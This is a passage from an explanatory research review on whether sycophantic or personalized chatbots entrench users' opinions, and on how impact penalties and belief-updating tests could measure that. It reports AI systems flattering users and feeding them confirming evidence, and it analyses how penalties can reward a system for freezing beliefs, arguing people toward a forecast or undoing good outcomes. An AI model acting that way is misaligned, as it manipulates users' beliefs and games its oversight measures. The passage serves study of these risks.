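People who played with the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although almost none of them had found the rule. People who saw random sequences lost most of their confidence, and nearly five times as many of them found the rule. A fifth chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking but not how to choose sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flattery matters less than which information a chatbot presents.

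Batista and Griffiths give a mathematical explanation of the result that doesn't require people to be biased. Suppose a hundred learners each think there is a 60 per cent chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 40 per cent chance that it is "any even numbers". Sixty of them suggest the first rule to a chatbot and forty suggest the second. The chatbot gives each learner a sequence that fits their suggestion, but the learners believe the sequences are drawn from the true rule. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two.

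All sixty learners who suggested the first rule then see a sequence that goes up by two, and so do about four of the others. Such a sequence is ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second, so each of these 64 learners now gives the first rule a probability of

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 94 per cent

The other 36 see a sequence that rules out the first rule. The average belief in that rule across all hundred people is 64 × 0.94 ÷ 100, or 60 per cent, the same as before, so the group has learned nothing even though each person is much surer. If the chatbot had ignored their suggestions and drawn from the true rule, about ninety of them would have seen a sequence that ruled out the wrong rule.

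A learner whose confidence has risen from 60 to 94 per cent still gives the same answer, but the odds in its favour have gone from 1.5 to 15. Evidence would now have to be ten times as strong to make the learner consider the two rules equally likely. Added confidence could entrench a belief in this way, although Batista and Griffiths did not test whether their participants resisted later evidence.

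The game suits this mechanism unusually well, because participants had no source of evidence except the chatbot and the first sequence encouraged a guess that was too narrow. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks, by contrast, people already had a full description of the problem, and the chatbot could help with arithmetic or point out something they had missed. Even without a tendency to please, the ordinary chatbot may have taken a stated guess as a request to check it. The size of the difference from the random-sequence group is also somewhat uncertain, because 16 per cent of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those who saw fitting sequences.

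Conlon and Schwardmann's data also show a hidden change of this kind. They recorded people's choices and also asked how sure people were that the right choice lay above or below a certain point. After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people who leaned opposite ways were 0.12 standard deviations further apart in this confidence than with no conversation, although their choices had barely moved. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, they were slightly closer together. A penalty that used "no conversation" as its inaction policy would therefore detect the more sycophantic chatbot's effect if it measured confidence, but miss it if it measured choices.

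Greater confidence is not always a sign of entrenchment. The ordinary chatbot also made people surer that their exact choice was the best one, and on decisions with a correct answer, their choices had improved. On decisions about personal preference, certainty rose by 0.13 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.20 with the more sycophantic one. Part of that rise may reflect useful advice, but we can't tell how much from the confidence ratings alone.

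### When opinions change equally often

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both opinions and confidence. They had 200 people discuss three proposals with a chatbot: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

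Sycophancy had no significant effect on how often participants changed their rating of the proposal, which they did in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, depending on the version. But this count does not distinguish people who became more extreme from people who moderated. Opinions moved away from the neutral point in 19 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 26 to 28 per cent of discussions with the others. Naveed and Fain do not report a statistical test of this difference.

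People's confidence did fall more often with the accuracy-first version, in 13.9 per cent of discussions compared with 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one. The average change in confidence did not differ significantly between versions, so looking only at averages would have missed this effect. The evidence for it is moderate. The direct comparison with the ordinary version is significant, but the overall test across all four versions falls just short of significance after a correction for the number of outcomes (p = 0.056). The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the accuracy-first version may have created doubts that people would not have had on their own.

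Users tend not to appreciate a chatbot that makes them doubt. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it was instructed to stay polite. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people like agreement up to roughly the level that ordinary chatbots already provide, which would reconcile these results. If so, a developer who relied on user ratings would have little reason to make a chatbot more sycophantic, and a reason not to make it less so.

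### Does a chatbot agree more once it knows the user?

The chatbots in these experiments had no information about most participants beyond what they said during the conversation. Many commercial chatbots now use past conversations or a stored profile of the user, which could help them tailor their agreement to that user's views.

*Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (Zewe) describes a test of this by Shomik Jain and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Penn State University. They had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks and collected about 90 queries from each. They compared how five models responded with and without this history. In four of the five, the history made the model more agreeable when it gave personal advice. A condensed profile of the user had the largest effect.

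Jain and colleagues also looked at whether the models mirrored users' political views when explaining politics. Mirroring increased only when the model could infer those views from the conversations, which participants said it did correctly about half the time. For some models, even unrelated text from invented conversations increased agreement, so part of the effect may come from the length of the history rather than what it reveals about the user.

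*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* reports more mixed results. Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, including details such as age, education and personality. When the models gave personal advice, the descriptions made them more emotionally validating, but also more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. When users asked whether they had been at fault in a dispute, the descriptions again made the models more validating, but no more likely to clear the users of blame.

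In debates, where the user objected to a position the model had taken, the model became more open to the user's side if it had the description. Kelley and Riedl also had one model, Qwen3, defend a position for ten rounds against a second copy of itself. The defender gave up its position more often when the challenger based its objections on invented personal experience than when the challenger used generic arguments.

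The two studies may disagree about advice because the models received different information. Two weeks of real conversations contain a person's opinions and their reasons, which a model can repeat back. A list of personality traits lacks these and may give the model something to question, such as whether a cautious person is avoiding a decision. The researchers also measured different things, and a chatbot can approve of what someone did while questioning how they described the problem.

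Neither study measured whether personalization affects what users think. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that any effect depends on which kind of agreement personalization increases. More validation alone might have little effect, because flattery was the weakest predictor of people's choices in their experiment. A profile that led a chatbot to leave out arguments against the user's view would probably have a larger effect.

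The experiments on people in this section were also too short to show whether a chatbot is holding back a slow change of mind. They measured opinions within a single session, which took about five minutes for the number game and an hour for Conlon and Schwardmann's ten decisions. Liu and colleagues' study, with 23 minutes of video, has the same limitation. Jain and colleagues' participants used a chatbot for two weeks, but the researchers used those conversations to test the models, not to follow the participants' opinions.

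## When does a baseline of natural change fail?

A baseline of natural change detects entrenchment if the person was about to change, the designers know how, and "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. Real cases rarely meet all three conditions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed impact penalties in general and found early results promising for some side effects, but important problems still unsolved. Applying these penalties to influence on people adds further difficulties, because people's opinions change slowly, in different directions and under one another's influence.

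### Slow change and short studies

An experiment can detect entrenchment only if people in the comparison group have had time to change. Suppose opinions on rent control have a standard deviation of 20 points. The woman's doubts would lower her support by 2 points in the first week, which is 0.1 standard deviations. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

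people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.1, the study needs about 1,570 people per group if everyone in it shares her doubts. If only one person in ten does, the average difference is a tenth as large, and the study needs a hundred times as many people.

| People needed per group | After one week | After ten weeks |
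|---|---|---|
| Everyone has her doubts | 1,570 | 37 |
| One person in ten has them | 157,000 | 3,700 |

Running the study longer therefore helps far more than recruiting more people. A null result from a single-session chatbot experiment is only weak evidence against slow entrenchment. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), on how people and chatbots shift each other's opinions over a conversation, argues that policymakers can't develop effective safeguards without evidence of how such influence accumulates.

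Asking people the same question at the start also helps. If the first answers correlate at 0.8 with the last ones, adjusting for them cuts the number of people needed by 64 per cent, from 1,570 to about 565. Researchers could also recruit people who say they are unsure, since more of them are likely to be changing their minds, but the result might not apply to anyone else.

### Changes that cancel out

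Suppose 200 people start at 50. Left alone, half would rise to 60 and half would fall to 40, but an agreeable assistant keeps them all at 50. The average is 50 either way, so a comparison of averages shows no effect, even though the assistant has stopped everyone from changing.

Researchers can keep opposite shifts from cancelling out if they know beforehand who is likely to move in which direction. Conlon and Schwardmann separated people by their initial leanings. In a single average, the ordinary chatbot's shifts of −0.113 and +0.103 would have almost disappeared.

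Without such knowledge, they can compare the spread of final answers in the two groups. If people's starting points have a standard deviation of 20 and their later moves are unrelated to where they started, the final standard deviation without the assistant is √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4, and with it 20. Detecting that difference takes about 630 people per group. Subtracting each person's first answer from their last is much more sensitive, because the changes have a standard deviation of 10 without the assistant and close to 0 with it. A few dozen people could be enough if they answer consistently.

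Tracking individuals is also safer than tracking a group's average or spread. If people with strong views would have moderated, entrenchment leaves the group more spread out than it would have been, so a test for reduced spread would miss it. If the people at 40 and the people at 60 would have swapped places, entrenchment changes neither the average nor the spread.

This problem is harder for an impact penalty, which has to score the system's effect on one user at a time. Suppose the designers know only that a man at 50 is equally likely to end up at 40 or 60. The table compares an assistant that keeps him at 50 with one that leaves him alone.

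| Deviation measure | Held at 50 | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average forecast | 0 | 10 |
| Average distance from the two possible outcomes | 10 | 10 |
| Average squared distance from the two outcomes | 100 | 200 |

None of these measures gives a better score for leaving him alone, and two give a better score for keeping him from changing. The average forecast is 50, his starting value, so the natural-change baseline is the same as a static one here.

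The distance formula that Carroll and colleagues proposed for recommenders in 2022 can fail in the same way. When a user's natural preferences are uncertain, the formula averages the distance over the possibilities. Because it only adds and subtracts values, this is the same as comparing the user with the average of those possibilities. If a listener values folk at 1 and might naturally have come to value it at 1.5 or 0.5, a recommender that holds him at 1 gets a deviation of zero. Their simulation avoids this case because tastes there differ only in direction, not in strength. If a recommender held a user's tastes in place when they might have turned 50 degrees either way, each pick would still add 0.36 to the deviation.

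The definition of influence in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper avoids this fault. It compares the probabilities of whole paths, so it counts keeping this man at 50 as influence. But designers can only estimate those probabilities from many similar people, some who have used the assistant and some who haven't. The resulting score describes the group, and it is unclear how to turn it into a reward for one conversation.

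### Several ways of doing nothing

Krakovna and colleagues define inaction as a null action at every step, but they note that Armstrong and Levinstein define it as nobody ever turning the system on. The two definitions are equivalent for a robot in a room with a vase, but they differ for a chatbot, because a user who asks about rent control and gets no reply may draw a conclusion from the silence or ask someone else.

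Doing nothing is sometimes the wrong standard. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills, so the penalty doesn't count spilled coffee against the agent. Following the road would be a better default, but they say such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task. Similarly, without an assistant, the woman might spend her evenings on a campaigners' forum where her support would rise to 75. An assistant that hardened her view to 75 would then have a deviation of zero.

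Researchers have used several stand-ins for inaction, and each leaves some influence in the baseline.

| Stand-in for doing nothing | Influence that remains in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Random recommendations | What the platform has in its catalogue |
| Chronological feed | Accounts the algorithm led the user to follow |
| No chatbot | Whatever the person does instead |
| A different chatbot | That chatbot's own selection of arguments |

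Carroll and colleagues present their random recommender only as an approximation of natural change, and they note that a recommender can also change what users believe about the content available. In their simulation, users expect future lists to resemble whatever was most common in the last one, and adjust their preferences to suit. The random feed was spread evenly over every kind of item because the catalogue was. If a music service's catalogue were mostly folk, a random feed would be mostly folk too, and listeners might drift towards folk. Designers using that feed as a baseline would count the drift as natural. A platform that decides what enters its catalogue therefore has some control over the baseline that designers use to judge it.

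In their later paper, Carroll and colleagues defend the inaction policy as a theoretical tool. They think designers should be more cautious about influence where it is especially hard to say what inaction would be. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give designers a number to put in the penalty.

Using several baselines at once only helps if designers can say how to combine them. For example, one entry on Carroll and colleagues' list of safe preference changes is no change at all. If a system only has to match one entry, a recommender that keeps its users' preferences from changing will pass. If a system has to match every entry, it can't pass when the entries conflict.

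It is better to choose the baseline that fits the decision. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to compare them with each other, while a school deciding whether to allow chatbots needs to know what pupils would do without one. The two comparisons can give different results, as they did for Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot, and neither is a general measure of how much the chatbot entrenches people.

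### Starting again from an entrenched person

The stepwise baseline takes the person as the system has left them, which becomes a problem if agreement also weakens their doubts.

Suppose each week of reassurance halves the speed of the woman's drift. Holding her at 60 then gives a deviation of 2 points in the first week, 1 in the second, half a point in the third, and so on. The deviations add up to about 4 over ten weeks, instead of the 20 they would have reached if her doubts had not weakened. Yet she is 13 points from where she would have been if the assistant had never discussed rent control.

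The penalty is also smaller when the assistant entrenches her more thoroughly. An assistant that removed all her doubts in the first week would have a total deviation of 2, because it would have no further change to prevent.

Inaction rollouts can fix this by comparing two forecasts of what happens if the system does nothing from now on. If the assistant reassures her once and then stops, she drifts more slowly and is forecast to reach 52.6 by week ten instead of 47.0, so the first week's deviation is 5.6, not 2. A second week of reassurance raises the forecast to 56.3, adding 3.7. Each comparison begins where the last one ended, so over ten weeks the deviations add up to the full 13.

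This works only if the forecasts include how agreement affects her doubts. If the designers assume each week that her current rate of drift will continue whatever the assistant does, the total is about 2.3, even less than without rollouts.

| Method, when each week of agreement halves her drift | Total deviation over ten weeks |
|---|---|
| One-step comparison | 4 |
| Rollouts that assume her current drift continues | 2.3 |
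| Rollouts that include the weakening of her doubts | 13 |

Krakovna and colleagues' own version adds up the discounted gaps at every later date. This gives different totals but depends on the forecasts in the same way. The researchers could assume a perfect model of their small grid worlds. To apply the method to people, designers would have to know how much a week of agreement reduces someone's readiness to change, which none of the chatbot experiments measured.

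Rollouts also miss entrenchment that happened before measurement began. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts for existing users of a recommender will miss some of the harm, because earlier systems may already have pushed these users' preferences to extremes. They therefore also estimate each user's initial preferences and simulate a different history from there.

This repair recovers only the person's initial preferences, not the rest of their state of mind, such as their expectations or doubts. If a recommender has kept someone from changing, their initial preferences may be easy to infer, because their later choices still reflect them. Predicting how that person would have changed is harder, because the model can only learn this from other users who did change. If the recommender has kept most other users from changing too, the records contain few examples of natural change.

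### When everyone else uses AI

Suppose the woman never uses the agreeable assistant, but her sister, her neighbours and her favourite columnist do. Fewer of them come to accept the arguments against rent control, so she hears those arguments less often. If her doubts now move her towards 50 instead of 40, her support after ten weeks is about 53.5. An otherwise identical woman whom the assistant has held at 60 is then 6.5 points above her, not 13. If the people around her kept her at 60 too, there would be no gap, and a comparison of users with non-users would find no entrenchment because it had spread to both groups. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it makes the two groups alike at the start but doesn't stop users from influencing non-users.

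*The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes a feedback loop that could bring a whole population into this state, and studies it using a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person makes a noisy measurement, hears the AI's estimate and combines the two according to how certain each seems. The AI then uses their estimates to update its own. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already reflects their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI learns from these overconfident opinions, and the double counting continues.

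Whether this runs out of control depends on the product

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's confidence and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. This is the factor by which confidence grows on one round trip from the people to the AI and back. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the true number. If it is more than 1, the probability that they do is zero. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough. At a product of 1.1, confidence from the first round has grown about 117-fold after 50 round trips, so chance errors in the early measurements outweigh what people learn later. In the researchers' numerical tests, all 15 runs at 1.1 settled on a false value, while runs at 0.9 approached the true one.

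In the model, lock-in can occur without bias or flattery if people and an AI trust each other and ignore where the other's confidence came from. But the model leaves out much that could prevent lock-in. The researchers point out that people check facts, that AI systems have sources of knowledge other than their users, and that people may trust each voice less as a group grows. People in the model also never talk to one another.

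The researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an expert authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views, and the cycle repeated. The run the paper shows in most detail lasted 200 rounds. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. The simulated people began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and ended close together at around 0.9.

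This shows a loss of diversity, but the simulated people often changed their minds along the way. It doesn't show that their final opinions would have resisted new evidence, and the researchers want to test that in later simulations. Because the same model played both the people and the authority, some of the convergence may come from that model's tendencies.

The real conversations come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 chats between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over about a year. The researchers removed messages that looked automated and used language models to extract the concepts people mentioned. They arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if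 they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair held a thousand concepts. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The researchers tested whether diversity fell over time, and whether its trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They used the second test because most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a switch points to the new version as the cause.

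| Test | Diversity of value-related concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell (p < 0.05) |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Trend at three version switches | Turned down each time (p < 0.05) |
| Heaviest users after a switch | Fell (p = 0.07) |

The evidence is mixed. Diversity rose for one of the two models. The researchers think this may be because people discovered more uses for it. The results at one of the three switches weakened or reversed when the researchers measured diversity in other ways. The analysis of the heaviest users controlled for who they were, their language and how long they had used the site. All six measures fell in that analysis, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

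The researchers call these results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new model version differs from the old one in more than its training data, and people may use it for different things if its strengths have changed. The records also show only what people typed, and someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral questions might still be changing their views on them. The results therefore suggest narrowing at most, and they don't establish that models trained on their users' opinions caused it.

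Other simulations suggest that the design of the loop matters. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 writers who use AI assistance. Their language lost variety faster, and lost more of it, when a shared model was repeatedly updated than under the simplest form of assistance. Giving more weight to each writer's own feedback raised the final diversity score from about 0.057 to 0.171. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by contrast, treats personalization as no escape from lock-in. Both could be right, because a population can stay varied even if no one in it changes.

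Experiments that mix people with AI systems don't all show narrowing either. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports Shiiku and colleagues' finding that networks of AI systems revising stories lost diversity, while networks that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Gaubert and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that opinions in mixed networks end up less polarized. Lower polarization might mean that people became more open to one another's arguments, or that they converged on the same view.

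One possible fix is to assign whole towns or schools, instead of individuals, to use an AI system or not. People in a comparison town would then mostly talk to others who don't use it, although they would still read the same national news. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests that AI companies run randomized trials, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter chatbots' replies. If these trials randomized individuals, they would detect a chatbot's direct effect on its users but miss most of the influence that reaches people through others. Opinion data from before chatbots existed would avoid that problem, but many other things have changed since then.

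### Pressure to follow the forecast

A penalty for leaving the natural course gives a system a reason to put people back on it. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and they observed it in their experiment with the rescued vase. Without a penalty, the agent nearly always left the vase safe. When the penalty used a baseline of inaction from the start and a version of relative reachability that accounts for how long each state takes to reach, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

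An app that helps people stop smoking could have the same incentive. Suppose it earns its reward when a man has gone a month without cigarettes, and the forecast is that he would have kept smoking. After that month, each day without a cigarette adds to the penalty, so the app scores higher if he starts again.

A wrong forecast can create this pressure even when the system has had no influence. Suppose the designers expect the woman to drop to 47, but she has found a good answer to her doubts and would have stayed at 60 on her own.

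| Assistant | Her support after ten weeks | Deviation from the forecast | Real influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the subject alone | 60 | 13 | 0 |
| Argues her down to the forecast | 47 | 0 | 13 |

If the penalty applies every week with β at 0.1, leaving her alone lowers the assistant's reward by 8.3, the same reduction as for agreeing with her when the forecast was right. The penalty is the same whether the assistant has held her at 60 or she would have stayed there anyway. If the assistant argues her down to 47, later records will show that she moved as predicted, and a model trained on them will make the same wrong forecast with more confidence.

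Such errors are hard to find because nobody observes the natural course. Carroll and colleagues' method for recommenders has to assume how people choose between items, and several different sets of preferences could explain the same choices. When they tested the method with a deliberately wrong assumption, the estimates stayed fairly accurate if the error was modest and got worse if it was larger. Designers can detect some of these errors by checking how well the model predicts real choices. But a model could predict what people choose from their current feed and still be wrong about how their tastes would have developed with a different one.

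One repair is for designers to use the same model to forecast the woman's opinion both with the assistant and without it. An error about her own drift then affects both forecasts, and leaving her alone scores 0 whatever the model predicts. Carroll and colleagues do this when they train a recommender entirely on simulated users. But the score no longer depends on the woman's real opinion, so it reflects the agreeable assistant's influence only if the model correctly predicts how agreement affects her.

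Designers could instead tolerate deviations within the forecast's margin of error. With a forecast of 47, give or take 15 points, the assistant would have no reason to argue her down from 60, but it would also incur no penalty for holding her there. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back, but it brings back the problem of starting from someone who is already entrenched.

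In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that allows a system to influence someone only if, in every state of mind they could come to have, that person would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. From the policies that pass, designers then choose one that can't be improved for some of those states of mind without becoming worse for others. The rule doesn't require people to stay near a forecast, so a system that follows it has no reason to push the woman towards 47 merely because someone predicted it.

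The rule still needs a definition of inaction, and it can be very restrictive. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing, because his ordinary self objects to being shown conspiracy theories. The rule could also be too permissive about entrenchment, since the agreeable assistant's reassurance would pass if the woman would welcome it as much at 47 as at 60.

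## What other measures could detect lost openness to change?

Every natural-change baseline requires forecasting what a person would have come to think without the system. Researchers can avoid that forecast by measuring, for example, how opinions shift after a well-run public discussion, how people respond to new evidence, which opinions they could still come to hold, or what the system shows them.

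### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

A deliberative poll records what a random sample of the public thinks about an issue before and after considering it carefully. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups with people who may disagree, and question experts with competing views. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s.

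*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls, with 2,460 American participants in total, as a standard for judging chatbots. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. The researchers asked 4,088 other Americans about the same proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed the proposals, and a control group talked about travel.

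Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the conversations too. The association was statistically significant for both US policy (p = 0.02) and AI policy (p = 0.01), and it did not appear in the control group. It also held among people who shared a party or started with similar opinions.

Unlike a static baseline, this standard treats a lack of change as a possible warning sign. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that rewarding models for keeping users' views the same might lead them to stop people from changing their minds. They regard a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern. A chatbot that kept everyone's opinion in place and one with no influence at all would both score about zero, so the score can't distinguish the agreeable assistant from the one that never discusses rent control.

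Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts. Suppose a poll raised support for two proposals by 1 and 0.5 points and lowered it for another by 0.5. A chatbot that produced shifts of 0.1, 0.05 and −0.05 would correlate perfectly with the poll, even though its shifts were only a tenth as large. Comparing sizes directly would be unfair, because the chatbot conversations lasted only ten minutes on average and included no briefing, group discussion or expert session.

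Opinions on US policy converged in the polls but spread out after the chatbot conversations, which might point to entrenchment. Their standard deviation fell by 0.13 in the polls, on a scale from 0 to 10, and rose by 0.11 after the conversations. It also rose by 0.10 after conversations on AI policy. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may be more inclined than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they note that their analysis doesn't confirm this.

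The evidence that chatbots increased the spread is weak. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so part of the rise may come from asking people the same questions twice. Participants were also not randomly assigned to a poll or a chatbot, and the polls took place between 2019 and 2023. Even if the chatbots were responsible for the missing moderation, they may only have failed to prompt a change, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, rather than stopped one already under way.

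With the deliberative standard, designers don't have to define inaction, but unlike a natural-change baseline, it doesn't estimate how a person's views would have changed naturally. The woman who would have drifted from 60 to 47 might have reached 35 or 65 in a deliberative poll. Organizers also have to choose what to include in the briefing materials, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for example, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

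They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. Such training could also reward the system for steering people towards the poll's result, which is the same pressure a wrong forecast creates.

### Does the direction of change follow from the starting belief?

Researchers can also look for entrenchment in how beliefs change, if those beliefs are expressed as probabilities, such as a 60 per cent belief that rent control has reduced the number of homes to let. A Bayesian, someone who follows the rules of probability, can't predict whether their next piece of evidence will raise or lower a belief. If they expected it to raise the belief, they would already have reason to raise it. Across many beliefs, researchers should therefore be unable to predict the direction of the next change from the starting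 level. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure departures from it by fitting a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the score. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, relative to the average change. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. Their term is narrower than entrenchment in general because it covers beliefs that harden but not beliefs that stay the same.

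Suppose a man puts the chances that four unrelated claims about his city are true at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After a month of talking to a chatbot, he puts them at 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.1, which average zero. To find the slope, multiply each change by the distance of its starting belief from the average of 0.5, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

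M = (0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03) ÷ (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.07 ÷ 0.20 = 0.35

For every 10 points higher a belief starts, its change is 3.5 points higher. Four claims are far too few to rule out chance, and He and colleagues used more than 100 questions for each result.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it loses:

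movement = sum of the squared changes in the belief

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

For a Bayesian, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both will be heads. Her belief starts at 0.25, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, her belief rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, her belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty she has lost by the end.

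On average, the man's uncertainty about the four claims falls by 0.041, but his movement is only 0.006. He has become surer than such small changes of mind can justify. Augenblick and Rabin show that strong confirmation bias, which they model as giving too much weight to an existing belief, produces this pattern.

### How a belief that never moves passes both tests

If none of the man's four beliefs had moved, the line would have no changes to predict, and movement and reduction in uncertainty would both be zero. Both tests would therefore give a perfect zero. The table compares this case with his actual month and with a month in which his beliefs moved the same distances towards the middle.

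| The man's four beliefs | Martingale Score | Movement minus uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Move away from the middle | 0.35 | −0.035 |
| Stay where they are | 0 | 0 |
| Move towards the middle | −0.35 | +0.035 |

This makes the tests unsuitable as a penalty. If his beliefs had moderated without the chatbot, they would have scored −0.35, which counts as overreaction. A chatbot that froze them would bring the score to zero, so a system penalized for any departure from zero would have a reason to freeze them, as it would with a static baseline. Developers could turn the score into a training objective for a model's own reasoning, as He and colleagues suggest, but the objective would have this flaw if it were applied to users' beliefs.

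Freezing passes the tests because they don't account for which evidence a person has seen. Someone who hears nothing new is right not to change their mind, even if an app has filtered out everything that might have changed it. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a single series of very small movements in belief can never show that a person is irrational.

The tests can also miss a problem when beliefs do move. In the earlier example based on Batista and Griffiths, a chatbot gave a hundred learners sequences that fitted their guesses, and the group learned nothing. Average movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.2025, so the movement test does not detect a problem. If all hundred had suggested the rule they thought more likely, all would have become surer of it. Average movement would then be 0.114 and uncertainty reduction 0.181, so the test would detect the problem.

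Random error in people's answers can hide entrenchment too. If someone reports too high a belief the first time, their next answer will probably be lower, which looks like a correction. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such errors make even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact on both tests. By the paper's formulas, independent errors with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points would on average bring both of the man's results to zero.

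A correction for the Martingale Score uses three readings of each belief. Researchers use the first reading to predict the change between the second and third, because the first reading's error isn't part of that change. For a simulated rational agent, the correction moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002. The method assumes that errors don't carry over from one reading to the next, so it could fail with people who remember their last answer and repeat it.

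### What the tests have found so far

He and colleagues built the Martingale Score to study how language models reason. They had a separate model judge how strongly a model's text supported a claim as its reasoning went on. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for questions from a Reddit debating forum. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. These results don't show whether chatbots entrench their users. He and colleagues leave recommender systems and other combinations of people and AI to future work.

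Researchers have applied the movement test to people, but in settings that don't isolate an AI system's influence. Augenblick and Rabin analysed more than 3,000 forecasters' predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20 per cent more movement than uncertainty reduction. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that movement in Americans' wage expectations was 518 per cent of uncertainty reduction, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this. Both averages suggest too much movement, the opposite of entrenchment. An experiment on chatbot users would therefore need a control group, because an average of zero excess movement might already be unusually low.

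These tests also don't apply to many opinions. Support for rent control depends partly on values, and no later event will prove it right or wrong. Augenblick and Rabin prove that even when people estimate a quantity, such as next year's rent, any series of changes in their estimates could be rational unless researchers know how large the surprises might be.

### Supplying the evidence

Researchers can detect a belief that never changes only if they know the person has seen a good reason to change it, and the simplest way to ensure that is to provide one. They could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or go without it for several months, then give both groups the same counterargument. If the chatbot users change their opinions less, the chatbot has probably made them less open to the counterargument, even if both groups held the same opinions just before hearing it.

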